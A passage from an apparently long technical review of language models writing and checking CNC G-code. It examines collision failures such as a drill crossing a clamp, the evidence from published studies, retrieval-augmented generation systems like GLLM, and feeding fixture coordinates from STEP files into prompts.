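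The rewritten program left out the milling of a pocket, which had made up 31% of the code, so all three new parts were scrap. It also left out G43, which applies the stored tool length, and G28, which returns the machine to its home position. The researchers put G43 back by hand before cutting anything.

The effect of omitting G43 depends on how the shop measures its tools. With the sheet-of-paper method, the stored value for each tool is the distance from machine home down to the workpiece. Without that offset, a command to go to Z5 means 5 mm above machine home, and the control normally stops with an alarm. Other shops measure each tool's length on a separate instrument and keep the rest of the distance in the work zero. There, the same command would send the spindle nose toward a point 5 mm above the plate, and the drill sticking out of it would hit the plate at rapid speed.

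The new program cut cycle time from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds, a saving of 34% (37% in the abstract), but 45 of the 54 seconds saved came from not cutting the missing pocket. The remaining operations took about 8% less time. Average surface roughness improved from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres, but the drawing allowed 3.2, so the original finish was already good enough.

The researchers offer three explanations: a bias in language models towards short output, a lack of geometric understanding, and training examples in which "optimising" code mostly means trimming it. Any of these could be right, and one rewritten program isn't enough to tell which. The request also didn't include an instruction to keep every feature. A machinist would assume this, and the model might have kept them all if told to. The researchers could easily have tested this by repeating the experiment with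 that instruction added.

An edit could also remove a clearance, which is harder to spot than a deleted pocket because a missing pocket is visible on the finished part. In the repaired two-hole program, the rise to Z20 adds nine seconds to the next feed move. A reader who wants a shorter cycle and doesn't know about the clamp would see the rise as unnecessary, but changing it back to Z5 would drive the drill into the clamp. Nobody seems to have tested whether models make this kind of edit.

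### What human checkers notice

Šket and colleagues conclude that an expert has to check the output, as do the Cluj-Napoca researchers. How useful a check is depends on who does it and what tools they use. A workshop at the University of California, San Diego, gives some idea of which errors novices catch.

Lesser and Ghazinejad (2026), in *Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students' CNC Programming Skills*, split engineering students into two groups. One group set up its toolpaths by hand in Fusion 360. The other used CAM Assist, a CloudNC add-on that generates toolpaths inside Fusion 360, so the study didn't test G-code written by a chatbot. Staff checked every student's toolpaths for safety before the student could run the mill, but Lesser and Ghazinejad don't report how many toolpaths the staff sent back.

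At the end, the students looked for mistakes in two prepared files. Staff had planted about 26, including a tool holder that hit the part, wrong speeds, and a badly chosen reference point. The best student found half. The CAM Assist group found 7 on average and the other group 4.5, possibly because the CAM Assist group had corrected the software's mistakes as part of its training. The CAM Assist group also proposed six changes that would have made things worse, while the other group proposed one. The CAM Assist group's results varied widely, and without the group sizes it's hard to tell whether a larger trial would show the same difference.

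The kinds of mistakes the students found are more informative than the averages. Students were best at finding holder collisions, which Fusion 360's simulation flags automatically. They were worst at finding omissions, such as a hole that should have gone all the way through the part but didn't. The pocket that ChatGPT left out is the same kind of error. A clamp that nobody has drawn is somewhat similar, but a student could at least check the hole against the part model, which doesn't show the clamp.

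Experienced shops check in more stages. A writer for AMT, a trade association for manufacturing technology, describes the usual order for a new program as simulation, then an "air cut" with no tools, workholding or stock in the machine, then perhaps a trial in wax. The two-hole program would pass the simulation unless someone had modelled the clamp, and it would pass the air cut because the clamp would not be in the machine. The wax trial would reveal the error if the machinist clamped the wax in the same way as the plate, but the collision would ruin the drill.

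### Ways a toolpath can hit something

A program can be wrong in space in several ways, and they differ in what breaks.

**A rapid through a clamp.** This happens at N80 on the two-hole plate. A 6 mm drill snaps when it hits the clamp. A 50 mm face mill, like the one in Šket and colleagues' tool list, is much stiffer, so more of the force would go into the clamp, the holder and the spindle bearings, and could knock the plate loose while the cutter is still turning. The operator has almost no time to react, because at 15 m a minute the drill covers the 7 mm to the clamp in about a tenth of a second, allowing for acceleration. Even with rapids turned down to 5%, as a cautious machinist might do on a first run, it takes only about half a second.

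**A retract that is too low** can break a tool even with no clamp on the table. If N70 raised the drill only to Z-1, its tip would still be inside the first hole when N80 moved it sideways. Removing a return to home, as ChatGPT did in Cluj-Napoca, can cause the same problem later. Without N110, the drill stays 5 mm above the plate when the program ends, and the next sideways move may start from there.

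**A wrong work zero** makes even a perfect program cut in the wrong place. If the operator sets the zero at the centre of the plate instead of its front left corner, everything shifts by 50 mm in X and 30 mm in Y. The drill misses the clamp by a wide margin, puts the first hole in the middle of the plate, and comes down for the second 20 mm behind the plate's back edge, where it may hit a vise jaw, a bolt or nothing. The error is in the control's offset table, not in the code. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) accordingly states that programmers have to understand the control's display as well as the language.

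A model can make a similar mistake by itself when it has to convert coordinates for a part that is turned over between operations. In *MillBill* (2026), agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made most of their errors in these conversions and in tool offsets.

A model may write a move that goes beyond the machine's axis limits. An industrial control normally checks each move against its stored limits and stops with an alarm, so the likely result is an unfinished part. A hobby machine may have no limit switches, in which case the carriage runs into the end of the rail and the motor slips. The control still counts the full move, so every later position is off by the same amount, much as with a wrong work zero.

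**The holder can hit an obstacle that the cutter clears.** Suppose the drill for the two-hole plate sticks out only 20 mm. When the tip is 5 mm deep in the first hole, the underside of the holder is level with the top of the clamp, at Z15. Any holder more than 20 mm across then presses on the clamp with 5 mm left to drill. The drill is moving at feed speed, 100 mm a minute, so an alert operator has a chance to stop it. If nobody does, the spinning holder grinds into the clamp and may shift the plate.

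**A clearance too small for the machine's errors.** Lee names two machine errors, servo lag and spindle runout. Servo lag is the delay between a commanded position and the axis reaching it. Spindle runout is a slight wobble that makes a tool cut wider than its diameter. An axis that is a hundredth of a second late at 15 m a minute trails by 2.5 mm. This does no harm on a straight line, where the tool only arrives late, but at a corner the tool can hit an obstacle right beside it if the control starts the sideways move before the upward one has finished.

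Machine inaccuracy is rarely the main problem. The Cluj-Napoca researchers put the real-world tolerance of their Haas at 0.01 to 0.02 mm, while a clamp positioned by hand can easily be a millimetre or more from where the program assumes. A half-millimetre gap above the clamp would be large enough to absorb any ordinary machine error, but it would disappear if the operator used a thicker clamp.

Most injuries come from objects thrown off the machine. The CNC Training Centre, a training company, based its safety rules on a lathe crash caused by people, with no AI involved. It advises operators to stand to one side of the chuck, the spinning part that grips the workpiece, and never to remove the interlocks, which keep a machine from running with its doors open. It also advises them to set a maximum spindle speed at the start of every program, which would reduce the effect of an error like the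 716,000 revolutions that Šket and colleagues deliberately inserted. On an enclosed mill, the door normally stops a broken drill, but many small routers have no enclosure.

### Which of these failures anyone has seen

Three of these entries are based on errors that models made, and a fourth on a partial case. The others are possibilities, but plausible ones, because human programmers have long had to guard against them.

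| Failure | Evidence from programs that models wrote or edited |
|---|---|
| Tool collides with the workpiece | Seen in simulation: GPT-3.5, Šket and colleagues |
| Program does not apply the tool length | Seen: ChatGPT deleted G43, and the researchers restored it before cutting, *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* |
| Coordinates wrong after the part is turned | Seen in simulation: GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 agents, *MillBill* |
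| Retract too low | Partly seen: ChatGPT deleted G28, but the researchers report no strike |
| Operator sets the wrong work zero | Possible; Lesser and Ghazinejad report a wrong reference point that staff planted |
| Holder hits part or clamp | Possible; staff planted a holder collision in the same test |
| Rapid through a clamp | Possible; no test looked for it |
| Travel beyond the axis limits | Possible |
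| Clearance too small | Possible; Lee gives no measurements |

In *Can I use ChatGPT for generating G-code?*, CloudNC advises users to treat a program from ChatGPT as a draft that needs heavy review and testing. It considers delegating comments and setup notes far less risky than delegating tool motion. The advice is reasonable, though CloudNC sells a competing product.

None of these studies measured how often a model's program drives the tool into clamps or a vise, so the rate is unknown for both old and new models. The Cluj-Napoca parts were held in real clamps, and the researchers mention no collisions. But those toolpaths began in SolidCAM, so the result is weak evidence that ChatGPT would have avoided the clamps on its own. The simulator behind *MillBill* has no fixtures.

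Most of the models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from May 2024, and the Cluj-Napoca researchers used the ChatGPT of late 2024 or early 2025. GPT-3.5's program for Šket and colleagues' cube caused a collision, while GPT-4o's produced a correct part, so there is little reason to expect a current model to forget the spindle command. Only the agents in *MillBill* are from 2026. The better one, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, left 94.3% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design without any feedback on its programs.

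None of these sources documents a crash or an injury from a program that a language model wrote. The AMT writer predicts an "epic machine crash" if someone runs a ChatGPT program without simulating it first. A contributor to the forum thread *AI Generated GCODE Software* guesses that a few crashes would cancel out the savings on a programmer's salary, but gives no repair costs. The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because a shop that wrecks a spindle has little reason to publicize it. Nobody has counted how many model-written programs have run on real machines, so even a handful of confirmed crashes would not be enough to calculate a crash rate.

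## Retrieved manuals and structured prompts

Some of the errors in those tests, such as the deleted G43, break rules in the machine's manual. One remedy is to put the relevant pages of the manual into the prompt. Another is to turn the free-form request into a structured prompt that lists every value the program needs. Abdelaal and colleagues tried both in GLLM. The structured prompts helped, but the manuals made the results worse.

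### How GLLM builds a program

GLLM starts from a plain-language description of the job. It extracts the parameters with StarCoder-3B, a small model that Abdelaal and colleagues fine-tuned on G-code from public GitHub repositories. The parameters are the material, the operation, the shape, the workpiece dimensions, the starting point, the home position, the tool path, whether the tool returns home, the depth of cut, the feed rate and the spindle speed. GLLM compares them with a checklist and asks the user for anything missing. It then draws the tool path, usually in 2D, and the user confirms that it is what they meant.

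GLLM prompts the user for missing values instead of guessing them, but only for values on its checklist. The published list omits clamps, clearance height and tool diameter. For the two-hole plate, GLLM would prompt the user for a missing feed rate but not for what holds the plate down.

Retrieval comes next. The software converts the text of the PDF manuals into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. It looks up the text closest to the request and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes a draft, and GLLM runs a series of checks on it:

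- Every command has to appear in a list of known G-code commands. "G022", a slip for the arc command G02, fails.
- No command may follow M30, which ends the program.
- The tool may not make a rapid move while it is cutting.
- In drilling, the tool may not move sideways below a preset safe height.
- The path in the program has to match the path that the user approved.

When a check fails, GLLM adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

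For a job with several shapes, such as a pocket with two islands in it, GLLM splits the description into one task per shape, generates and checks the code for each, and joins the resulting programs. Abdelaal and colleagues describe no further automatic check of the joined program. This is a gap because the moves from one shape to the next are where a tool is likely to cross a clamp.

### Measuring the distance between two paths

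The last check uses the Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of points are. For each point in one set, find the nearest point in the other set and note the distance. The largest of these distances shows how far the first set strays from the second. Then do the same in the other direction and keep the larger of the two results. For sets A and B:

$$H(A,B)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\Big\}$$

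Suppose the user has approved holes at X6 Y10 and X6 Y50. The model's program puts the first hole in the right place, drills the second 3 mm short at X6 Y47, and adds an unwanted third hole at X36 Y50. The largest distance from an approved point to its nearest programmed point is 3 mm. The largest distance from a programmed point to its nearest approved point is 30 mm, because of the unwanted hole. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 30 mm. Measuring only from the approved points would have missed the extra hole.

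GLLM accepts the program if the distance is below a preset tolerance. Otherwise, it puts the distance in the error message. The model can infer from a message containing "30 mm" that something is wrong, but not which hole to move.

The measure also ignores the order of the points. If GLLM compares only the corner points of a path, the distance for a 10 mm square is zero even when the program visits the corners in the wrong order and cuts along both diagonals. Adding points along each line would reveal this error, because the diagonals pass through the centre of the square, 5 mm from the nearest side. Abdelaal and colleagues don't specify whether GLLM compares only the corners or also points along the lines.

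### The two-hole plate in GLLM

GLLM uses only the X and Y coordinates for this comparison. In the colliding program, those are X6 Y10 from N40 and X6 Y50 from N80, since all the other moves are in Z. If the user gave the first hole as the starting point and approved a path from there to the second hole, the two sets of points are identical and the distance is zero.

Two safe versions of the program show that this result has little to do with the clamp. One raises the drill to Z20 before it crosses. The other stays at Z5 but goes around the clamp through X20 Y10 and X20 Y50, leaving 5 mm between the drill's edge and the clamp.

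| Program | Hits the clamp? | Distance from the approved path |
|---|---|---|
| Original, crosses at Z5 | Yes | 0 mm |
| Crosses at Z20 | No | 0 mm |
| Goes around the clamp at Z5 | No | 14 mm |

With any tolerance under 14 mm, GLLM would accept the program that breaks the drill and reject the one that goes around the clamp. The error message would then push the model back towards the straight line.

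The safe-height check does use Z and could catch the error. With the safe height set to 20 mm, N80 fails because the drill moves sideways at Z5, and the model gets a message about it, but with 5 mm, N80 passes. The check therefore helps only if the preset height is above the top of the clamp, which is at Z15. Abdelaal and colleagues describe a safe height as one that puts the tool above the workpiece or at a designated clearance level. Z5 is above this workpiece, so a user could reasonably choose it without thinking of the clamp.

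A single safe height is a crude form of geometric grounding if somebody has measured the tallest object on the table. It doesn't work for milling, though, because a milling cutter has to move sideways below the surface to cut.

The rule against rapid moves while cutting might flag N80 by accident. GLLM determines whether the tool is cutting from commands such as those that start the spindle and the feed, and both are active by that line. But the model could satisfy the rule by changing G00 to G01, and the drill would then hit the clamp at 100 mm a minute.

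After all the checks, the user can load the program into CAMotics, a free simulator that shows the machining in 3D. GLLM's list of parameters includes nothing that would add a clamp to that simulation.

### What the evaluation measured

Abdelaal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Zephyr-7B, CodeLlama-7B and their own version of StarCoder-3B. Each model had to write programs for five milling jobs (a square, a hexagon, an irregular outline, a circle, and a rectangular pocket with two round islands) and for drilling a grid of holes. The results are averages over five runs.

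With unstructured prompts and no retrieval, CodeLlama and StarCoder succeeded about 80% of the time. With retrieval, success fell for all four models, a drop the paper calls noticeable but doesn't quantify in the text. With structured prompts, success reached 100% on most jobs, and CodeLlama and StarCoder had perfect scores. The comparison with and without retrieval covers only unstructured prompts, so it is unknown whether retrieving manuals also lowers success when a model has a complete form to work from.

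If each run produced one program per job, a score of 100% on a job means five successes out of five. A model with a true success rate of 70% would get that result about one time in six. The pattern across several models and jobs is more convincing than any single score.

A bigger problem is that a program counted as successful if it passed GLLM's own checks, which had also supplied the error messages. None of the six jobs included a fixture, so a program whose toolpath would have passed through a clamp could still count towards the 100%.

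The structured prompt also makes the task easier, which limits what the scores show. The tool path is one of the parameters on the form, so the user has approved the points the tool must visit before the model writes any code. The model mostly has to turn those points into G01 lines, and the path comparison tests whether the code visits them. That's useful, and probably the right division of labour for a model with 3 billion parameters, but most of the spatial decisions come earlier, when the user describes the path and looks at the picture.

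### Why the manuals may have hurt

Abdelaal and colleagues call the fall unexpected and suggest that retrieval adds complexity. They didn't test any cause, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The wording of the prompt is one possible cause. GLLM's retrieval step uses software from LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, and Abdelaal and colleagues write that it loads a ready-made question-answering prompt. LangChain's documentation has an example that fits this description, using a stock prompt named "retrieval-qa-chat". A prompt written for answering questions from documents may be a poor way to ask for a complete program.

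Small models may also lose track of the task when the prompt contains extra text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models general-knowledge questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. Of the questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly on its own, it got 51% wrong after ordinary retrieval and 42% wrong even when the passage was certain to contain the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse in both cases. In a smaller test, telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

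Three of GLLM's four models were in this size range. But Pandey tested short factual answers, and strict scoring marked some correct answers wrong because they were too wordy. Results for code are similar, though the effect is smaller. In *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026), adding unhelpful retrieved code to the prompt lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score for similarity to the correct program from 18.1 to 14.4. The test selected cases where retrieval had gone wrong, so it shows how much harm bad retrieval can do, not how often it happens.

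The manuals may have contained little that the models needed. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), seven models wrote Python classes, with or without two similar classes as examples. When the instructions were partly complete, the examples raised the share of tests passed by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points for five of the models. When the instructions were complete, the examples produced no significant gain, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

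That result doesn't mean that retrieval should have helped GLLM's unstructured prompts, which could leave things out. A similar class can show how to fill a gap in the instructions, but a G-code manual can't supply the depth of a pocket that the user forgot to mention. It may even supply a wrong one, because a model might copy the coordinates in the manual's sample programs. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports type errors in generated code that suggest this sort of mismatch between a retrieved template and the task.

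A few extra runs could narrow down the cause. Replacing the manual pages with unrelated text of the same length would show whether any extra text hurts the results. Keeping the pages but rewriting the instructions around them would test whether the instructions are at fault. Repeating the comparison with current models would also help, since all four in the study are years old. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scored about the same with and without retrieved examples, so a strong model may neither gain nor lose much from retrieval.

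### Facts from a knowledge graph

Later systems retrieve text more selectively and in smaller pieces. In *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o convert nine machining documents into a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each state a relation between two things, such as "5-axis milling machine, has, five axes of motion". The graph stores each of its 4,329 facts with the passage it came from. For each question, the system finds the facts closest in meaning, can follow links to neighbouring facts, and puts them all into the prompt.

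Using the graph raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice questions about machining numbers from 37% to 58%. GPT-4o scored 67% without help. When asked an open-ended question about the diameter of a number 82 drill, the small model answered 0.820 inches, confusing the drill's number with its size. With the graph, it gave the correct figure of 0.0125 inches. The first answer was about 65 times too large, and a program written for a drill of that diameter would be useless.

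The result also limits how far Pandey's findings apply, since small models can evidently use retrieved text when it consists of short, exact facts that match the question. Hoang and colleagues made the matching easy, however, because they had GPT-4o write the questions from the same documents that went into the graph. On some questions, a model also scores better by quoting the document than by using good judgement. For example, the expected cutting speed for drilling 4140 steel was 90 feet a minute. Without the graph, GPT-4o suggested 70 to 100 for annealed steel and a high-speed-steel drill, which is arguably more useful to a machinist because it names the conditions.

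The study measured answers to questions and generated no toolpaths. Nearly half of the facts in the graph come from a beginner's guide that includes examples of workholding, so the graph may contain sound general advice about clamps, but it can't contain the position of the clamp on the two-hole plate.

### Retrieval for robot programs

Research on industrial robots is closer to machining because the output is a program that moves a machine. Two groups of researchers at Chalmers University of Technology worked with RAPID, the programming language of ABB's robots.

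Salunkhe, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing RAGs for robot code generation*, used retrieved robot programs and manuals to generate code, and compared it with ChatGPT-4o's. They judged their own system more accurate and better at including task details, and its output easier to trace to a source, but they give no counts. The one comparison they print uses a request to move the robot from point A to point B.

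They fault ChatGPT for incorrect coordinates, but the request gave no coordinates. Their own system's program also contains positions for both points, which it must have invented or copied from a retrieved example. Filling in missing positions is much the same failure as the Z5 in the two-hole program. The robot also picks up a workpiece, which this request didn't ask for, though another sample request in the paper does.

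*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from ABB's manual and 106 working programs from a vehicle manufacturer. On 30 test queries, 52% of what the system retrieved was relevant when it searched only the documentation, and 68% when it also searched the programs. Users describe tasks, such as picking a part from a conveyor, while manuals describe commands, and the example programs help connect the two. GLLM retrieved only from manuals, which may be another reason it gained nothing.

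Without retrieval, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one passed a check of its content. The others had faults such as commands that don't exist in RAPID. Six of the ten reviewed programs from the full system passed. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and reviews weren't matched, but a manual ought to prevent errors like invented commands.

| Study | What the system retrieves | What the researchers measured | Effect |
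|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelaal and colleagues | G-code and machine manuals | Programs that passed the system's own checks | Success fell for all four models |
| Hoang and colleagues | Facts from nine machining documents | Answers to questions about those documents | Accuracy on numerical questions rose by up to 25 points |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Robot programs and manuals | Quality of code, without scores | Judged better than ChatGPT-4o |
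| Zhou and colleagues | A robot manual and 106 working programs | Relevance of retrieved text; content of programs | Fewer invented commands, in a small sample |

None of the four studies tested whether retrieval keeps a tool or a robot from hitting a fixture. Zhou and colleagues included a geometric failure that retrieval didn't prevent. A robot with a suction cup had to release boxes on a pallet. The program set the release point 40 mm above the top of a box 100 mm tall. For a 200 mm box, the same setting put the release point 60 mm inside the box. The cup failed to release the box, even though the code was valid and the robot could reach every position.

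The correct setting was 140 mm. It depended on which box was in the cell, so no manual or template could have supplied it. Zhou and colleagues got the height of the box from the simulated scene. Lee also uses the term retrieval-augmented generation for this kind of lookup, in which software takes the coordinates of the stock and fixtures from a CAD model and adds them to the prompt.

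## Putting workspace coordinates into the prompt

Lee's version of retrieval gives the model the position of every obstacle before it writes any G-code. A separate program then checks the result for collisions, but the coordinates alone should change the output. If the prompt states that a clamp reaches Z15, the model should be less likely to move the tool across it at Z5. Lee describes the retrieval step in detail and publishes code for part of it, though the published code would not find the clamp on the two-hole plate.

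### From a STEP file to a prompt

The procedure starts from a STEP file that should contain the part, the uncut stock and the fixtures.

1. OpenCASCADE, an open-source geometry library, reads the file and builds the solid bodies in memory.
2. The extractor goes through the faces of those bodies one at a time and identifies each as a plane, a cylinder, a sphere or some other surface.
3. It reads off the surface's dimensions, such as the radius and centre of a round clamp.
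4. The system enlarges the obstacles by a safety margin, ε, to allow for errors in the machine.
5. It writes the enlarged obstacles into the prompt, together with the stock, the travel limits of each axis, and the radius and length of the tool.

A STEP file normally describes only the stock and the fixtures. The travel limits come from the machine's documentation and the tool's dimensions come from a tool library, so a working system has to combine these sources and express them in the same coordinates.

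For the margin, Lee uses a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one shape to every point of another:

$$A\oplus B=\{a+b \mid a\in A,\ b\in B\}$$

Here A is the obstacle and B is a cube that reaches ε from its centre along each axis. If the obstacle is a box aligned with the axes, the sum moves each of its faces outwards by ε. With ε = 2 mm, the clamp on the two-hole plate, which spans X -20 to 12, Y 20 to 40 and Z 0 to 15, grows to span X -22 to 14, Y 18 to 42 and Z -2 to 17. The corners move further, about 3.5 mm along the diagonal, because B is a cube and not a ball.

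Lee suspects that models plan paths with almost no clearance, and enlarging the clamp in the prompt would make this less dangerous. A model that crossed at Z17.1 would barely clear the enlarged clamp but pass 2.1 mm above the real one. The margin can't exceed 7 mm, though, because that is all the free space between the drill and the clamp when the drill is over either hole. With ε = 8, the enlarged clamp would overlap both holes, and the model could not do the job without breaking a rule.

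Such a prompt for the two-hole plate could look like this. It assumes a plate 20 mm thick and a machine with 600 by 400 by 450 mm of travel that *MillBill* treats as typical.

```
Positions are in mm from work zero G54, at the front left corner
of the plate. Z0 is the plate's top face.

TRAVEL    X-250 to 350, Y-170 to 230, drill tip Z-150 to 300
STOCK     X0 to 100, Y0 to 60, Z-20 to 0
CLAMP 1   X-22 to 14, Y18 to 42, Z-2 to 17
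          (includes a 2 mm margin, but not the drill's radius)
TOOL 1    drill, radius 3, reaches 30 below the holder
HOLDER    radius 20
RAPIDS    all axes start together; the path may bend

Neither the drill nor the holder may enter CLAMP 1.
Drill two holes 10 mm deep, at X6 Y10 and X6 Y50.
```

Given this information, a model needs only to compare 5 with 17 to reject the crossing at Z5. The lines about the holder and the rapids go beyond Lee's list, which covers the cutter but not its holder.

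The remark about the drill's radius matters if the model routes the drill around the clamp. A path at X14.5 stays outside the enlarged box, but the drill's edge would still cut half a millimetre into the real clamp. The software could also add the drill's radius to the box in X and Y. The drill's centre would then have to avoid the region X -25 to 17 and Y 15 to 45 whenever the tip is below Z17, and the model could treat the drill as a point. But the region is correct for only one tool, so a job with ten cutters would need ten regions per clamp, and more for the holders.

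The margin may also get counted twice. In Lee's text, the prompt and the checker both receive the enlarged obstacles, and the checker also enlarges the tool by ε. Taken literally, a crossing at Z18 would satisfy the prompt but fail the check, because the checker lowers the drill's tip to Z16 and compares it with a clamp whose top has been raised to Z17. The real gap is 3 mm, which is more than the 2 mm margin. The checker should enlarge the tool or the obstacles, but not both.

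### What the published code extracts

Lee includes a Python program for the extraction and an excerpt of the report it produced from a test file. The program names the type of every surface but gives dimensions only for cylinders and spheres. For a plane, the report contains the word "PLANE" but not the plane's location. Nine of the 13 surfaces in the excerpt are planes.

The lack of positions for flat faces is a serious gap, because flat faces enclose most vise jaws and many clamps. Suppose a STEP file contains the finished two-hole plate and its clamp. The plate has eight flat faces, if the holes have flat bottoms, and the clamp has six. The program would give no position for any of these 14 faces. It would report coordinates only for the walls of the two holes, each with a radius of 3 mm, at X6 Y10 and X6 Y50. If the system then treated cylinders as obstacles and enlarged them by 2 mm,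 the prompt would mark the two drilling locations as forbidden and omit the clamp.

Even for cylinders, the report lacks much of what a prompt would need. The program reads a radius and a location from an OpenCASCADE object that, according to Open CASCADE's *gp_Cylinder Class Reference*, describes an infinite surface. The source code in Open CASCADE's *Geom CylindricalSurface* gives the equation:

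$$S(U,V)=\text{Location}+R\cos U\,\mathbf{x}+R\sin U\,\mathbf{y}+V\,\mathbf{z}$$

U runs around the cylinder and V runs along its axis without limit, so the location is the point on the axis where V is zero. Lee's program labels it "Center", but it need not be the cylinder's midpoint. Three of the four cylinders in the printed report share the value Z-100, perhaps because the designer drew their outlines on one plane. The program doesn't print the direction of the axis, so an upright pin and a bar lying on the table could produce identical entries. It also doesn't print where the cylinder ends, so the entry doesn't show whether a tool must rise 15 mm or 150 mm to clear it.

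The report doesn't distinguish a hole from a solid post. Both have a cylindrical face, and they differ in which side of it the metal is on. The STEP file records this, and other software uses it. To measure a hole, *MillBill* collects the concave cylindrical faces that share an axis, then derives the diameter, the depth, the shape of the bottom and whether the hole goes all the way through.

Lee's own example seems to involve this kind of confusion. The paper describes a fixture as a cylinder with a 20 mm radius at X-245 and Z-100. Those are the values of surface 6 in the report, which comes from a file named nist_ctc_01_asme1_rd.stp. CTC stands for Combined Test Case. According to *MBE PMI Validation and Conformance Testing Project*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each of these cases specifies one of five part geometries for testing how CAD software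 handles dimensions, tolerances and similar notes. NIST's *Download Free CAD Models, STEP Files, and Test Results* mentions that cases 2 and 4 fit together in an assembly, but gives no partner for case 1. The cylinder is therefore a feature of a part, such as a hole or a rounded corner. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee calls the NIST geometry the target part.

The test shows that the program can open an industry-standard file and read numbers from it, but not that it can find a clamp, since the file has none. Lee's sample prompt includes two clamps as boxes, which the paper says come directly from the extracted geometry. The published program can't have made those boxes by itself, because it doesn't compute boxes and has no way to label a surface as a clamp.

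A smaller error affects the totals at the top of the report, which are presented as counts of unique corners and edges. The program counts each corner once for every edge of every face that meets there, so it would report 48 corners instead of 8 for the plate before drilling. This doesn't affect the obstacle data, but it would confuse anyone who compared the report with a drawing.

### What a usable extractor would add

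A better extractor would process whole solids before faces. For each solid, OpenCASCADE can compute a bounding box, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it. For the clamp on the two-hole plate, the box gives the six numbers the prompt needs.

Bounding boxes fit other fixtures less well. If the operator turned the same clamp by 45 degrees, its 32 by 20 mm outline would need a box about 37 mm square, which covers twice the area and might rule out a hole that the drill can reach. A vise causes more trouble, because a box around the whole vise also contains the workpiece between its jaws, so a program that avoided the box could not cut anything. The base and each jaw need separate boxes.

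The boxes also need labels. Lee's program combines everything in the file into one shape and numbers the faces in a single sequence, so the report doesn't distinguish the plate, which the drill has to cut, from the clamp, which it has to avoid. STEP files can store the name of each body, and OpenCASCADE has another reader that preserves these names. A person would still have to check them, because the designer may have kept a default name like "Body 3" instead of typing "clamp".

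Finally, the extractor has to convert the coordinates. A designer chooses an origin that suits the drawing, while the G-code uses the work zero that the operator sets on the machine. The conversion rotates each point and then shifts it:

$$p_{\text{work}}=R\,p_{\text{CAD}}+t$$

Suppose the designer put the origin at the centre of the plate's underside. No rotation is necessary, and the shift t is 50 mm in X, 30 mm in Y and -20 mm in Z. In the CAD file the clamp fills X -70 to -38, Y -10 to 10 and Z 20 to 35. If the software copied those numbers into the prompt without converting them, the prompt would place the clamp 38 mm to the left of the plate. The model could then compare N80 with the clamp and correctly conclude from its input that the two are far apart, and the drill could hit the clamp and break.

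Software should do this conversion, because the agents in *MillBill* made many of their errors at this step. Even after a correct conversion, the coordinates are right only if the operator puts the clamp where the CAD model has it.

### Systems that already give a model geometry

Lee expects the added coordinates to raise the chance of a safe program on the first attempt "significantly", but reports no test of this. The closest evidence comes from the frontier agents that *MillBill* used for comparison. They received the part and the stock as STEP files, along with the material, the tool library and instructions on which coordinates to use. They could write Python to examine the files, so they had access to the exact geometry rather than just a summary, but they got no feedback on their G-code.

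The GPT-6 Astra agent got an average of 94.3% of the surface within tolerance, against 83.0% for the Claude Opus 5.5 agent, but it failed almost completely on some parts. On one that needed machining from six sides, it got 1.1% of the surface right, while the Opus agent got 87.8%. Even with two rounds of feedback, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, averaged 7.9% on the 82 parts for which it wrote valid programs, which is less than the 10.6% that uncut stock would have scored.

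Exact geometry can therefore help a strong model a lot, but it may not help a weak one at all. But a short list of boxes is much easier to use than a STEP file, so the Qwen result may underestimate Lee's method. The scores also measure the shape of the finished part, and the files contained no fixtures, so the scores can't show how often an agent would have hit one.

*MillBill* also describes two related systems. Design-to-Plan coordinates several language-model agents that plan from 3D models and drawings, but it stops before generating toolpaths that could be checked for collisions. CNCGEN learns toolpaths from solid models by training on a large set of machining data, not by using coordinates in a prompt.

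The forum post *Programming a Computer Numerical Control Machine with GPT-4* describes an early trial in which the YouTuber CamInstructor gave ChatGPT dimensioned drawings and asked for G-code. The model could read the drawings and infer how to make the part, but it had trouble with basic arithmetic. A drawing of a part normally omits the clamp for the same reason that its STEP file does, so better arithmetic would not have supplied it.

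A picture of the machine could show the setup. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, GPT-4.1 received 16 lathe programs, each paired with a screenshot of the lathe's control panel. It had to read three indicator lights, one of which shows whether the collet, the sleeve that grips the stock, is clamped. The instructions included rules for comparing the lights with the program, such as that the collet must be clamped before the spindle starts. Seven worked examples improved the model's error detection overall. Checking the collet light could prevent an accident with loose stock, but the light doesn't show where the collet is, so the model can't use it to plan a path around the collet.

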